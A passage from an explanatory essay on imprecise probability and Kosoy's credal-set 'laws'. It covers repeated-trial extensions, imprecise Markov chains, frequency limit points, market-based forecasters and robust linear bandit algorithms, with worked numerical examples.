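So a single distribution can learn the copy rule even when the first bits are incomputable. But no computer can run Solomonoff induction, with or without the rescaling, and Kosoy's argument is about agents with limited computing power. For such agents, a prior over the free bits is a substantial assumption that they have good reason to think is false.

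### Where laws come from

The recipe starts with a regularity but includes no method for finding one. In Kosoy's traffic example, the regularity comes from knowledge of traffic. A modeller builds an analytical model or a simulation and divides its unknown parameters into two groups. Those that hardly change over time become part of the hypothesis, and nature chooses the values of those that change unpredictably. If the modeller mistakes a changing parameter for a constant one, the credal set may exclude what really happens.

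One can also combine simple laws into more complex ones. In the AXRP interview, Kosoy describes a logic in which "and" means taking the intersection of two credal sets and "or" means taking the convex hull of their union. This logic doesn't follow all the rules of ordinary logic. For example, one law could be that a bit is a fair coin toss, another that it is always 0, and a third that it is always 1. The hull of "always 0" and "always 1" contains every distribution over the bit, so "fair, and either always 0 or always 1" permits the fair coin. In ordinary logic, that statement is equivalent to "fair and always 0, or fair and always 1", but here the latter permits no distribution. Kosoy hoped that this logic would allow efficient algorithms for learning and using laws, but had not proved this.

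Kosoy has also suggested deriving laws from hypotheses that are too hard to compute. The agent's designer starts with a prior that favours short descriptions, and replaces each hypothesis with a tractable law that the hypothesis obeys. The law is a coarsening of the hypothesis, because it keeps some features and leaves the rest free. Suppose three intractable programs have prior weights of 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Each generates the first bit of every pair in its own way, but all three repeat that bit as the second. If the copy rule replaces all three, it receives their combined weight of 1/2.

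This was Kosoy's answer to how anyone can assign probabilities to a list of hypotheses that does not contain the truth. Even if the truth is too complex to be on the list, it may obey one of the partial laws on the list.

The suggestion leaves the choice of coarsening open. Every hypothesis obeys many laws, including the trivial law that permits everything, and different choices lead to different priors. It may also be hard to determine which laws a program obeys if nobody can run it. The suggestion therefore explains what the weights of laws could mean, but does not yet give a way to calculate them.

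Kosoy explains in the interview how to combine the weighted laws into a single credal set. Each member of the new set is a weighted average of distributions, one from each law. Suppose the copy rule has weight 0.9 and the trivial law has weight 0.1. The probability that the next pair matches is then between 0.9 and 1, and the probability that its first bit is a 1 is still anywhere from 0 to 1. The combined set is a contamination class with ε = 0.1, except that the whole copy-rule set replaces the single best guess.

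## What the set says about repeated trials

A credal set for one trial does not determine the credal set for several trials. Suppose the probability that the next bit is a 1 lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The probability that two successive bits are equal also depends on how the probability for the first bit relates to the probability for the second.

### Three extensions of one interval

The strictest extension assumes that the bits are i.i.d. and that only p, the probability of a 1, is unknown. Two bits are then equal with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 0.50 when p = 0.5 and rises to 0.52 at both ends of the interval. The lower probability that two bits are equal is therefore 0.50.

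A looser extension allows independent chances. The bits still do not affect each other, but each has its own probability of being 1. If these probabilities are p and q, the bits match with probability

  pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

The probability that the two trials have the same outcome, pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), is linear in p and q separately, so its minimum lies at endpoints of the interval. It is 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 when p and q are both 0.4, but 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.48 when one is 0.4 and the other is 0.6.

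The loosest extension allows a responsive source, whose probability of a 1 can depend on the earlier bits but always stays in the interval. The probability of another 1 after a 1 can be as low as 0.4, and so can the probability of another 0 after a 0, because the probability of a 1 can be as high as 0.6. The lower probability that the two bits match is therefore 0.4, whatever the first bit's probability.

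| Extension | Lower probability of a match | Upper probability of a match |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed chance | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Independent chances | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Responsive source | 0.40 | 0.60 |

A maximin agent would therefore pay up to $50, $48 or $40 for a bet that pays $100 on a match, even though the interval for each bit is the same.

Independent chances and a responsive source give the same bounds on the probability of any particular sequence, such as 0101010101. That probability is a product with one factor for each bit, and independent chances can make every factor as large or as small as the interval allows. The bounds can differ for an event that includes several sequences. For example, two bits match if they are 00 or 11, and only a source that responds to the first bit can make a match as unlikely as the interval allows whether that bit is 0 or 1.

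The choice matters even more for the first bits under the copy rule, where the interval runs from 0 to 1. An analyst who assumed these bits had an unknown fixed chance would conclude that two successive first bits match with probability at least 0.5. Under the copy rule, the lower probability of a match is 0, because the rule allows the first bits to alternate.

### The same local sets in a Markov chain

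An imprecise Markov chain gives each state a credal set for the next state. *Average Behaviour in Discrete-Time Imprecise Markov Chains* (T'Joens and De Bock, 2021) distinguishes three versions. Under "repetition independence", one unknown table of transition probabilities applies at every step. Under "complete independence", the table may change with time, and under "epistemic irrelevance", the probabilities may depend on the whole history. *Reversible Imprecise Markov Chains* (2025) makes the same division under partly different names and notes that each set of processes is strictly larger than the one before.

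These versions do not exactly match the three extensions above, because a Markov chain always lets the next state depend on the current one. If we treat the bits as a chain with the interval from 0.4 to 0.6 after either bit, even a constant table can make repetition unlikely, so the lower probability of a match is 0.40 in all three versions.

Other events do separate them. One of T'Joens and De Bock's examples has two states, which we can picture as a machine running or resting. The machine always rests the day after it runs. The day after it rests, it may run with any probability from 0 to 1. Suppose it runs on Monday and therefore rests on Tuesday, and someone needs it on Thursday.

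Suppose the table is constant, and let r be the probability that the machine runs the day after it rests. The machine runs on Thursday only if it rests on Wednesday and then starts. The probability of this is (1 − r)r, which is at most 1/4. If the table can change from day to day, the machine can be certain to rest on Wednesday and certain to run on Thursday, so the upper probability of running on Thursday is 1.

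All three versions give the same upper bound on the expected long-run share of running days. The machine never runs two days in a row, so this bound tends to 1/2, and a machine that strictly alternates reaches it. T'Joens and De Bock prove that whenever the bounds on the expected long-run average of a function of the state converge to values that don't depend on the starting state, those values are the same in all three versions. The choice of version therefore matters to someone who needs the machine on a particular day, but not to someone who cares only about average use.

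### Long-run frequencies

If the chance is fixed at p, the share of ones converges to p with probability 1, but if the chances are independent, it need not converge at all. *Data Models With Two Manifestations of Imprecision* (Fröhlich and Williamson, 2024) illustrates this with two coins that land heads with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3. Tossing them alternately makes the share of heads converge to 1/2, but using each coin for longer and longer runs can make the share swing between 4/9 and 1/2 forever.

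A limit point is a value that the share comes arbitrarily close to infinitely often. Fröhlich and Williamson prove that independent chances can produce any nonempty, closed, connected set of limit points within the convex hull of the permitted distributions. For the interval from 0.4 to 0.6, the limit points can therefore be any single number in it or fill any closed interval inside it. With probability one, a responsive source's share of ones also has no limit point below 0.4 or above 0.6.

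A stable share is thus weak evidence of a fixed chance. The alternating coins produce a stable share of heads, although only a third of one coin's tosses land heads. The share of ones also converges to 1/2 for the responsive source that makes matches as unlikely as possible.

Counting how often successive bits match is more informative. With a fixed chance, the share of matches converges to a number between 0.50 and 0.52. With independent chances, its limit points can be as low as 0.48, and with a responsive source, as low as 0.40. So someone who always guesses that the next bit will repeat the last one will be right at least half the time in the long run if the chance is fixed, but may be right only 40 per cent of the time if the source is responsive.

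### Limit points in place of a limit

Frequentists define the probability of an outcome as the limit of its relative frequency, so an outcome whose frequency never settles has no probability. Kosoy regards this as normal in practice, because nobody has an infinite series of identical experiments. Kosoy proposes replacing the limit with the convex hull of all the limit points, which is a credal set.

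Fröhlich, Derr and Williamson (2023) develop a theory of this kind in *Strictly Frequentist Imprecise Probability*, building on earlier work by Victor Ivanenko. The lower probability of an event is the smallest limit point of its relative frequency, and the upper probability is the largest. They also prove a converse for finitely many outcomes: every credal set is the convex hull of the limit points of some sequence's relative frequencies.

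Taking the hull adds nothing when there are two outcomes. The nth observation changes the share of ones by at most 1/n, so a share that keeps moving between two values must keep passing close to every value in between. With three outcomes, the frequencies can circle the edge of a region forever without approaching its centre. The hull fills in the region without changing the highest or lowest limit point of any average payoff, so Fröhlich and colleagues treat two sequences with the same hull as equivalent for decisions about long-run averages.

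The hull describes how one sequence behaved, and its source may have been able to produce a much wider range of behavior. If the first bits under the copy rule come from a fair coin, the pairs 11 and 00 each have a limiting frequency of 1/2. The hull then contains only that distribution, while the copy rule permits every probability distribution over the two pairs.

The same difficulty affects attempts to estimate lower probabilities from frequencies. *Statistical inference with belief functions* (2026) describes a method that Walley and Terrence Fine published in 1982. The estimate is the smallest relative frequency observed since some starting point, which moves later as data accumulate. But a source that can use any probability from 0.4 to 0.6 can use 0.5 every time, and the estimate would then approach 0.5 instead of the lower probability, 0.4. This is consistent with Walley and Fine's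 guarantee, which is only that the lower probability of a bad estimate becomes negligible compared with that of a good one. Both can be close to zero.

Limit points also don't record the order of outcomes. The sequence 01010101… has the single limit point 1/2, although anyone who notices the pattern can predict every bit. In the example with long runs of two coins, Fröhlich and Williamson point out that a gambler who knows when the coins change can win without limit against someone whose prices come from the interval between 4/9 and 1/2. In their view, whether this matters depends on the decision, since an insurer that cares only about total losses may need nothing more than the averages.

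### Sequences that are random for an interval

Betting gives a stricter test. In the approach De Cooman and De Bock use, a forecaster announces an interval for the probability that the next bit is 1, and a sceptic may buy a bet on 1 at the upper end or sell one at the lower end. Roughly, a sequence is random for the forecasts if no computable betting strategy that starts with a finite stake and never borrows can win without limit. A computable sequence with infinitely many zeros and infinitely many ones, such as 01010101…, is random for only one constant interval, the one from 0 to 1.

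If a sequence is random for the constant interval from 0.4 to 0.6, the limit points of its running share of ones must lie in that interval. The same is true of any infinite subsequence that a computable rule picks out, even if the rule looks at the earlier bits before deciding whether to include the next one.

Sometimes an interval is only a simplification. Suppose the bits are random for forecasts that alternate between 0.4 and 0.6. De Cooman and De Bock show that the bits are also random for a constant interval exactly when it contains both 0.4 and 0.6. The imprecision comes from ignoring the alternation, and a forecaster who accounts for it can give a single number each time.

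But their theorem mentioned earlier shows that, for some sequences, no computable forecasts more precise than the interval are adequate. To prove it, they list the computable forecasting methods, as one can list computer programs, and construct a source whose probabilities stay inside the interval. For each method whose forecasts are always narrower than the interval by some margin, the source's probabilities lie far from those forecasts infinitely often. A sequence that is random for this source is also random for the interval, but all of these narrower methods fail on it.

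The source in this proof has a precise probability for every bit, but no computer can calculate them all. *On the (dis)similarities between stationary imprecise and non-stationary precise uncertainty models* (2022) also limits the theorem to computable forecasts. The theorem therefore supports Kosoy's argument about agents with limited computing power, for whom an interval may be the best description available even after unlimited observation. It does not show that some processes lack precise probabilities.

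### Which extension each construction uses

The IDM assumes a fixed chance for each category, but its interval for the next observation is not an interval for that chance. With four ones, four zeros and s = 2, the IDM gives the next bit a probability of 0.4 to 0.6 of being 1. Its probability that the next two bits match runs from 60/110 to 62/110, or about 0.55 to 0.56, whereas a fixed chance between 0.4 and 0.6 would give 0.50 to 0.52. The IDM's range is higher because each prior gives some weight to chances well outside the interval, and bits match more often when the chance is further from 0.5.

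A standard confidence interval limits the chance itself. If the interval runs from 0.4 to 0.6 and we use it as a credal set, the lower probability of a match is 0.50.

A contamination class is compatible with any of the extensions, so its user has to choose one. Suppose p0 is a fair coin and ε is 0.2, with a faulty recorder that replaces each bit with probability ε. The probability of a recorded 1 is then between 0.4 and 0.6. If the substitutes always come from the same distribution, the chance of a recorded 1 is the same on every trial. If that distribution drifts on a schedule unrelated to the bits, the trials are independent but have unequal chances. If it depends on the last recorded bit, the source is responsive.

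The user could also contaminate the distribution of the whole sequence. Then, with probability 0.2, none of the bits come from the coin. The lower probability of a match is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40, the same as for a responsive source, but here the long-run share of ones could, with probability up to 0.2, converge to any value from 0 to 1.

Appel and Kosoy use the responsive extension because they let nature react to the agent's past actions. In one of their examples, an AI system manages investments, and some price movements come from rivals who learn from its earlier trades. Neither a fixed chance nor a schedule of independent chances could describe how those rivals behave.

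Each arm's credal set stays constant in Kosoy's bandits, so a learner can still learn something about the arms. Ordinary bandits already allow a weaker dependence on the past, in which an arm's expected reward stays fixed while the rest of its distribution may vary with the history. Kosoy notes that this only worsens the constants in the regret bounds, because the proofs can replace Hoeffding's inequality with the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, which does not require independence.

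The responsive extension can apply even when there is no opponent. T'Joens and De Bock consider it especially suitable when the sets express a person's beliefs, as in Walley's theory. Someone may be willing to bet on the next bit at the same prices whatever the earlier bits were, without believing that the bits are independent. The interval from 0.4 to 0.6 then applies after every history, and the lower probability of a match is again 0.40.

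## Learning from new data: narrowing one set or choosing among laws

Suppose that many more pairs arrive, that all of them match and that 60 per cent begin with a 1. The interval for the probability that the next pair begins with a 1 then has these widths:

| Pairs observed | IDM with s = 2 | 95 per cent confidence interval | Copy rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.020 | 0.27 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.0020 | 0.086 | 1 |
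| 10,000 | 0.00020 | 0.027 | 1 |

The IDM's width is s/(N + s), so ten times as many pairs make the interval about a tenth as wide. The confidence interval, which comes from Hoeffding's inequality, shrinks in proportion to 1/√N and needs a hundred times as many pairs to become a tenth as wide. (The exact lower bound for copying approaches 1 faster. After N matches and no failures, it is about 1 − 3/N.)

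The copy rule's interval never narrows, because no record of first bits can exclude anything the rule permits. The data can still change how far an agent relies on the copy rule instead of on other laws. Learning then means finding out which laws hold. Several may hold at once, as the copy rule could with a law that every tenth pair begins with a 0.

### Scoring a law only where it makes a forecast

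Bayes' rule compares hypotheses by the probability each assigns to the data, but the copy rule doesn't assign the data a single probability. Any particular ten matching pairs have lower probability 0 and upper probability 1 under the copy rule. They have the same bounds under the trivial law, which permits everything, so the bounds don't show that the copy rule fits the data any better.

One solution is to fill the gaps in the law with the forecaster's own forecasts. Suppose a forecaster mixes two hypotheses:

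- **The completed copy rule, with weight 1/100.** It gives probability 1 to the second bit repeating the first. For each first bit, it uses whatever probability the forecaster announces.
- **The rest, with weight 99/100.** This can be any ordinary predictor that gives every bit a probability.

The definition is circular, but it still determines the forecaster's probability. If the rest gives a first bit probability q of being 1 and the copy rule has weight w, the forecaster's probability p must satisfy p = wp + (1 − w)q, so p = q. Both hypotheses give the first bit the same probability, so observing it does not change their weights.

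The weights change only on second bits. Let c be the probability that the forecaster gives to a match, which we can think of as its price for a ticket that pays $1 if the bits match. When they do match, Bayes' rule divides the copy rule's weight by c. After n matches at prices c_1 to c_n, the weight is therefore

  (1/100) / (c_1 × c_2 × … × c_n).

A weight can't exceed 1, so the product of the prices is at least 1/100. Taking logarithms gives

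  −ln c_1 − ln c_2 − … − ln c_n ≤ ln 100 ≈ 4.61.

The left side is the forecaster's total log loss on the copied bits. The log loss of a forecast is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Each probability below 0.9 adds more than 0.105 to the total, so 44 of them would add more than 4.61. The forecaster can therefore give copying a probability below 0.9 at most 43 times, however long the sequence is. This holds for any first bits, even if an opponent chooses each one after seeing the forecasts.

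Learning is often faster than this. If the rest treats all bits as tosses of a fair coin, the price starts at 0.505 and is above 0.9 from the tenth pair on. The method also corrects the earlier failure, in which an agent came to trust a hypothesis that predicted the first bits well but gave copying a probability of only 0.6. If that hypothesis is the rest, the price of copying passes 0.9 after twelve matches, because its success in predicting the first bits no longer counts against the copy rule.

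The bound limits how many low prices there can be, but not when they occur. If the rest also predicts copying for the first million pairs, the copy rule's weight hardly grows over those pairs. If the rest then stopped predicting copying, the low prices would come after the millionth pair.

The same method works with many laws. On each bit, the forecast is the weighted average of the forecasts from the hypotheses that make one, and laws that make none keep their weights. Each true law has its own bound, so if the law about every tenth pair also starts with a weight of 1/100, the forecaster can violate it by a similar margin at most 43 times. The weights don't have to converge on a single hypothesis, because a law's weight stops growing once the forecasts agree with it.

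A prior over laws is therefore easier to understand as a list of starting stakes than as a list of probabilities that each law is true. The stakes add up to 1, even though several laws may hold at once. A small stake does not hurt prediction much. With a stake of one in a million, the limit on low prices would be 131 instead of 43.

### Gamblers who bet against a forecaster

Some laws do not fix any bit's distribution completely. For example, the noisy-sensor law only requires each of three symbols to have probability at least 0.1. Kosoy's 2017 paper on forecasting covers these laws too. Its main theorem is that, for any countable list of laws, there is a forecaster whose forecasts converge to every true law on the list.

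After each observation, this forecaster announces a distribution over the entire future. Conditioning the law's members on the observations so far gives a set to compare with the forecast. If the true process obeys the law, the distance between the forecast and this set tends to 0 with probability 1, even if the process reacts to the forecasts.

The proof treats the forecast as the prices in a betting market:

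1. **Each law has its own gamblers.** When a forecast lies outside a law's convex set, a plane separates the two. The plane corresponds to a bet that is worth more than its price under every distribution the law permits. If the forecast gives a sensor reading of 2 a probability of 0.04, for example, a $1 ticket on that reading costs 4 cents but is worth at least 10 cents on average.
2. **The gamblers bet prudently.** Their stakes depend on how far the forecast is from the law, and their expected profit is at least a fixed fraction of the amount at risk. A gambler waits until its earlier bets are nearly settled before it places more.
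3. **The forecaster chooses prices at which the gamblers can't profit as a group.** It combines their bets with weights that limit the group's possible losses, and announces a forecast at which the combined bet can't gain, whatever happens next.
4. **Each gambler's winnings are therefore bounded.** The group never makes a profit and the other gamblers can lose only a limited amount, so no single gambler can win without limit.
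5. **The forecasts have to approach every true law.** If a law holds but the forecasts keep straying from it, its gambler makes favourable bets forever and wins without limit with probability 1. This contradicts step 4.

Step 3 is simplest for a single ticket. If the gamblers would buy it at any price, the forecaster charges $1, and nobody can profit. If they would sell it at any price, the forecaster sets the price to $0. Otherwise, some price makes them want neither to buy nor to sell, because their demand changes continuously with the price. For distributions over whole sequences, a fixed-point theorem guarantees that suitable prices exist. Kosoy adapted the approach from logical induction, a theory in which traders bet on mathematical statements.

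For the copy rule, the theorem implies that the probability of a match any fixed number of pairs ahead tends to 1, but not that the probability of all future pairs matching does. Ordinary Bayesian learning gives a stronger guarantee when one of its hypotheses is true, because its forecasts of the entire future then become reliable together. The theorem also gives no rate of convergence, and a fixed-point argument shows that the right prices exist but gives no practical way to find them.

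Appel and Kosoy use a similar market to obtain a rate when the numbers of laws and possible observations are finite. They measure error by the squared Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no outcome in common. With probability at least 1 − δ, the total expected error relative to any true law is at most

  ln(2 × number of laws / δ),

regardless of how many rounds there are. With 50 laws and δ = 0.01, this is about 9.2. If each observation is a pair of bits and the copy rule is one of the laws, an error of 0.1 corresponds to a match probability of 0.81. Such low forecasts can then occur at most 92 times.

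### Solomonoff induction and its own forecasts

The bound of 43 depends on the forecaster's mixture containing the completed copy rule, which refers to the forecaster's own probabilities. Solomonoff induction may not meet this condition, because no program can calculate its probabilities, so its mixture of programs isn't guaranteed to contain a hypothesis that uses them on the free bits. Lattimore and colleagues use this to construct a sequence on which the version without rescaling fails to learn the copy rule. They choose the first bits using the predictor's own forecasts. Their proof for the rescaled version is completely different from the standard ones.

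Kusum removes the obstacle with a reflective oracle, an idealised device that programs can query about the behaviour of other programs that use the same device. The oracle answers at random where any definite answer would create a contradiction. The predictor's mixture then includes hypotheses that use its own forecasts.

Kusum's theorem applies to any law that sets computable lower and upper bounds on the probability of the next bit. If a process obeys the law, the distance between the forecast and the permitted interval tends to 0 with probability 1. The expected total of the squared distances is at most

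  (K + C) × (ln 2)/2,

where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the bounds, and C is a constant that does not depend on the law. If K + C were 20, the total would be at most 6.9, and the expected number of forecasts more than 0.1 outside the interval would be at most 693.

The theorem also covers patterns that involve chance, such as a second bit that repeats the first with probability 0.8. Lattimore and colleagues had asked whether rescaled Solomonoff induction can learn such patterns. Kusum answers the question for the reflective version but leaves it open for the ordinary one. The reflective version is no more practical than the ordinary one, since no computer can calculate a suitable oracle exactly.

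### Obeying a law without identifying it

A forecast can lie inside a law's credal set without identifying the set. Suppose bits come in blocks of 100, where one unknown position always contains a 1 and the other 99 are free. A forecaster that predicts a 1 at every position satisfies this law whichever position is fixed.

*Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) studies the harder task of naming the outcomes the law permits. Before each observation, the learner announces a set of outcomes. It makes an overconfidence mistake if the set leaves out what then happens, and an underconfidence mistake if the set includes an outcome the law forbids.

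The blocks of 100 bits are a version of one of Kosoy's examples. A simple learner announces "only 1" at each position until it sees a 0 there, and then announces "0 or 1". It makes at most 99 mistakes, and no deterministic learner can guarantee fewer over 100 blocks. If the 100 hypotheses each predicted a single value for every bit, a learner that followed the majority of the unrefuted hypotheses would make at most six mistakes. The partial laws in this example are harder to tell apart because a 1 can occur at any position, so only a 0 rules out a hypothesis. A learner that announces "0 or 1" at the fixed position also gets no sign of its mistake.

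Kosoy proves that, apart from logarithmic factors, the number of mistakes over N observations either stays bounded, grows like √N or grows like N, depending on the collection of laws. In all three cases, Kosoy assumes that one of the laws in the collection is true.

Even a learner that has stopped making mistakes may not know the whole permitted set, because some permitted outcomes may never occur. Earlier work on a related problem avoided this by assuming that the outcomes were uniform random draws from the permitted set. Without such an assumption, the learner can't distinguish a forbidden outcome from a permitted one that never occurs.

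### Regret against a law

For an agent that acts, identifying the law matters only if it improves the agent's rewards. In a robust bandit problem, the value of a law is its maximin value,

  V = max over arms x of [min over P in h(x) of E_P[reward]],

where h(x) is the credal set for arm x. Regret against the law over T rounds is

  T × V − expected total reward.

Suppose the keeper never has more than 25 red balls among the 100 in the urn, and the agent can bet on either colour for a prize of $1. The law's value is $0.75 per round, which the agent can secure in expectation by betting on black. Over 1,000 rounds that comes to $750, so an agent with expected winnings of $730 has a regret of $20. If the keeper uses very few red balls and the agent's expected winnings are $900, its regret is −$150.

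Appel and Kosoy measure regret against what someone who knew the law could guarantee, which may be less than what the best action in hindsight would achieve. They choose this weaker standard because of an earlier impossibility result. In some robust decision problems with several steps per episode, regret relative to the best action in hindsight must grow exponentially with the length of the episode.

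When several laws hold at once, an agent with low regret against all of them earns, in the long run, at least about what the most favourable one guarantees. The urn also satisfies the law "never more than 40 red balls", which guarantees only $0.60 per round. An agent that learns to have low regret against both laws will still average at least about $0.75 per round in the long run.

One can also average the regret over a prior on laws. If this average is at most R, the regret against a law with weight w is at most R/w, because the worst-case regret against a law can't be negative. A law with a weight of 1/100 could therefore have 100 times the average regret. A small weight weakens this bound much more than it weakened the prediction bound, which depended only on ln(1/w).

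Appel and Kosoy's general algorithm combines their market with a rule for choosing actions. It looks for actions that would either perform well if a plausible law were true or provide evidence that the current forecast does not fit that law. Forecasts that merely obey the laws are not enough for this. If a law guarantees an expected reward of at least 0.7 and the actual average is 0.8, a forecast of 0.9 obeys the law but is too optimistic. The market therefore includes a pessimistic gambler, who profits whenever the forecasts overestimate the reward.

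For robust linear bandits, where equations restrict the mean outcome of each arm, the algorithm's regret grows like √T, apart from logarithmic factors. The earlier bound from Kosoy's thesis also grew like √T, but it grew with the square of the number of unknown parameters in the law, while the new bound grows linearly with that number. For tasks in which the agent moves between a limited number of states, Appel and Kosoy improve the growth rate from T^(2/3) to √T. They do not provide an efficient way to run the algorithm in either case.

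### A guessed set that grows

Kosoy and Pathak give two polynomial-time algorithms for robust linear bandits, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some power of T and the size of the problem. The simpler one estimates the law from data, while the law leaves nature free to choose among the permitted outcomes. It therefore applies the candidate reading to the law's parameters and the menu reading to the outcomes.

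For example, suppose an outcome is a pair of numbers (y_1, y_2) in a disc of radius 1 around the origin. The unknown law is y_1 + y_2 = 0.7, like the fixed total of trips in the traffic example. It permits any mean outcome on the part of this line inside the disc, where y_2 ranges from about −0.26 to 0.96. The agent's reward is y_2.

Suppose for now that there is no random noise and that the mean outcome in the first group of rounds is (0.5, 0.2). Every line through this point is still a possible law. If the mean in the next group is (0.1, 0.6), only the line through both points and the trivial law that permits the whole disc remain possible. The set of candidate laws has narrowed, as a confidence set would. Meanwhile, the set of outcomes the agent has reason to think are permitted has grown from nothing to a point and then to a segment of the line.

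The guessed set of outcomes grows because an observation can show that the law permits an outcome but not that it forbids one. After the first group, it would be wrong to conclude that the mean must stay near (0.5, 0.2). The second group shows another outcome that the law permits and does not correct an error in the first.

The algorithm keeps its guess in the form of an ellipsoid. It writes each arm x and outcome y as a single list of numbers, (1, x, y), because the lists that satisfy the law's equations then form a flat subspace through the origin. The ellipsoid starts as a ball around the origin, so small that it contains no possible outcome for any arm. The algorithm divides the T rounds into blocks of n rounds and repeats four steps:

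1. If the ellipsoid contains no outcome for some arm, choose that arm. Otherwise, choose the arm whose worst outcome in the ellipsoid is best.
2. Play the arm for the whole block and average the outcomes.
3. If the average lies outside the ellipsoid, stretch the ellipsoid to include it.
4. If the average lies inside, leave the ellipsoid unchanged.

With long blocks, the guess after the two groups above is approximately the segment between the two averages. The agent then values the arm at 0.2, the lowest y_2 on this segment, although the law permits values down to −0.26. If nature later produces an average of (0.7, 0), the agent may lose reward for one block, but the guess expands. If nature never leaves the segment, the agent never discovers that the law permits anything else, but it doesn't need to, because its reward is at least as high as it expected.

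Kosoy and Pathak's agent is optimistic in the same sense as ordinary bandit algorithms, but its set grows instead of shrinking. The standard linear bandit algorithm that Kosoy describes in the thesis keeps a confidence set for the unknown parameters and values each arm by the most favourable parameters in the set, so its valuations fall as the set shrinks. The agent values each arm by the least favourable outcome in its guess, so its valuations fall as the guess grows.

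Playing in blocks reduces the effect of noise. A single outcome may be far from its mean, but the average of n outcomes is usually within about 1/√n of the average of the means that nature chose. With high probability, the ellipsoid therefore extends no further than about 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors, from the law's true subspace.

In a block that leaves the ellipsoid unchanged, the average reward is at least V minus about 1/√n, so the block's regret is at most about √n. There are at most T/n such blocks, so together they contribute at most about T/√n to the regret. A block that stretches the ellipsoid can lose as much as n rounds' worth of reward, but the number of stretches is limited because each one increases the ellipsoid's volume by at least a constant factor. If the list (1, x, y) contains q numbers, there are at most q(4 + 2 log₂ n) stretches. With q = 4 and a billion rounds in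 blocks of a million, at most 175 of the 1,000 blocks can stretch the ellipsoid.

Longer blocks reduce the regret due to noise but increase the regret from each stretch. The two effects balance when n is about T^(2/3), and the total regret then also grows like T^(2/3), apart from logarithmic factors.

### A faster algorithm and the limits of efficiency

The second algorithm reduces the growth of regret to √T. It allows outcomes outside the ellipsoid, but adds a penalty to their reward that grows with their distance from it. It also recomputes the average after every round and ends the block once there is enough evidence that the average lies outside the ellipsoid. A large departure may therefore end the block after a few rounds, whereas the simpler algorithm would continue to the end. Over a million rounds, √T is 1,000 and T^(2/3) is 10,000, although constants and logarithmic factors also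 matter. According to the paper's AI-use disclosure, GPT-6 Astra found this improvement when given the researchers' accumulated notes.

The rate can be improved only in its logarithmic factors, because robust linear bandits include ordinary ones, for which every algorithm has a worst-case regret of at least order √T.

The efficient algorithms require both the arms and the outcomes to form balls. Kosoy and Pathak prove that small changes make the problem NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as a large class of problems with no known efficient algorithm. This happens if the arms form a general polytope, if the law's equations include products of three quantities instead of two, or if the outcomes form a simplex.

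The simplex matters because the possible probability distributions over a finite list of outcomes, such as the pairs 11, 00, 01 and 10, always form one. Four outcomes cause no difficulty by themselves, since the hardness result concerns problems of growing size. But the result does mean that one can't extend the efficient algorithm to arbitrary linear laws about probabilities merely by replacing the ball with a simplex.

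For these three changes, the problem is hard even when the agent knows the law, because finding the arm with the best worst case is NP-hard. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a problem in which learning to act well under an unknown law is computationally hard, even though finding the best arm for a known law is easy. When there are few arms, a standard algorithm for adversarial bandits is efficient, and its regret grows with the square root of the product of the number of arms and T.

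## Acting on the set: what each construction gains and loses

Suppose that before every pair of bits an agent is offered two tickets. One costs $0.90 and pays $1 if the bits match. The other costs $0.40 and pays $1 if the first bit is a 1. Refusing costs nothing, so a maximin agent buys a ticket only when the lower probability that it pays is above its price.

### A ticket on copying

Assume that every pair so far has matched. The lower probability of another match then depends on how the agent built its set:

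| How the agent built its set | Lower probability after N matches | When it buys at $0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| IDM on pairs, s = 2 | N/(N + 2) | Breaks even at 18 matches, buys from 19 |
| Exact 95 per cent bound | 0.05^(1/N) | From 29 matches |
| Observed frequencies, contaminated with ε = 0.1 | 0.9 | Never does better than break even |
| Copy rule held as a law | 1 | From the first pair |

The longer wait under the exact bound protects against bad luck. A source whose bits match nine times in ten produces 18 matches in a row with probability 0.15, but 29 in a row with probability 0.047. An agent that assumes the copy rule has no such protection and would pay $0.99 for the ticket before seeing any data. An IDM user who counts single bits would never buy the ticket, because the estimated probability of a match would stay near one half.

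A learner that starts out unsure of the copy rule, with a stake of 1/100 on it, forecasts a match with probability below 0.9 at most 43 times, by the bound on its log loss. It refuses the ticket only on those occasions, so it forgoes at most $4.30. This is more than the $1.80 that the IDM user forgoes before breaking even, or the $2.90 for the user of the exact bound. However, the learner's guarantee holds for any first bits, and it does not require choosing pairs as the categories or assuming that they are exchangeable.

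### A ticket on the first bit

Six of the ten pairs began with a 1, so the lower probability of a 1 under the IDM with s = 2 is 6/12. The agent buys the $0.40 ticket and expects to gain at least $0.10. If the share of ones stays at about 0.6, an agent using Hoeffding's bound buys the ticket only after 47 pairs, when the lower end of the 95 per cent interval passes 0.4. An agent that has only the copy rule never buys the ticket, because the lower probability of a 1 remains 0.

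If the first bits come from a coin that gives a 1 with probability 0.6, a buyer who refuses misses out on an average of $0.20 per round, or $200 over 1,000 rounds. If an opponent sets the first bit, the buyer can lose the full $0.40 on each purchase.

The IDM user would stop buying during a long run of zeros. After the ten pairs, four zeros in a row would reduce its lower probability for a 1 to 6/16, which is below the price. But an opponent who knows the agent's rule can keep it losing by setting the bit to 0 whenever the agent buys and to 1 whenever it refuses. The share of ones then settles near 0.4. The agent buys in about 60 per cent of rounds and loses each time it buys, for an average loss of about $0.24 a round. An agent with a confidence interval would do about as badly, because its lower bound also converges to the observed share. Bits that react to the agent's purchases violate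 the sampling model of both methods.

A learner with several laws can limit both costs. Suppose it has low regret against the trivial law, which permits everything, and against the law that every first bit is a 1 with probability at least 0.5. The trivial law guarantees $0 a round, which the learner can get by refusing, so low regret against it means that the learner's average loss tends to zero whatever an opponent does. If the source is the 0.6 coin, the second law also holds and guarantees $0.10 a round, so the learner's average gain must reach about that much. In Appel and Kosoy's terms, the learner exploits an environment that is not adversarial.

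The agent can meet the guarantee and still earn less than it could. Each ticket gains $0.20 on average, so the agent can reach $0.10 a round by buying in only half of the rounds. If the law's bound were "at least 0.59" instead of "at least 0.5", the agent would have to buy in about 95 per cent of them. How much the learner must earn from a harmless source depends on how closely one of its laws fits that source.

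### Omega chooses the question

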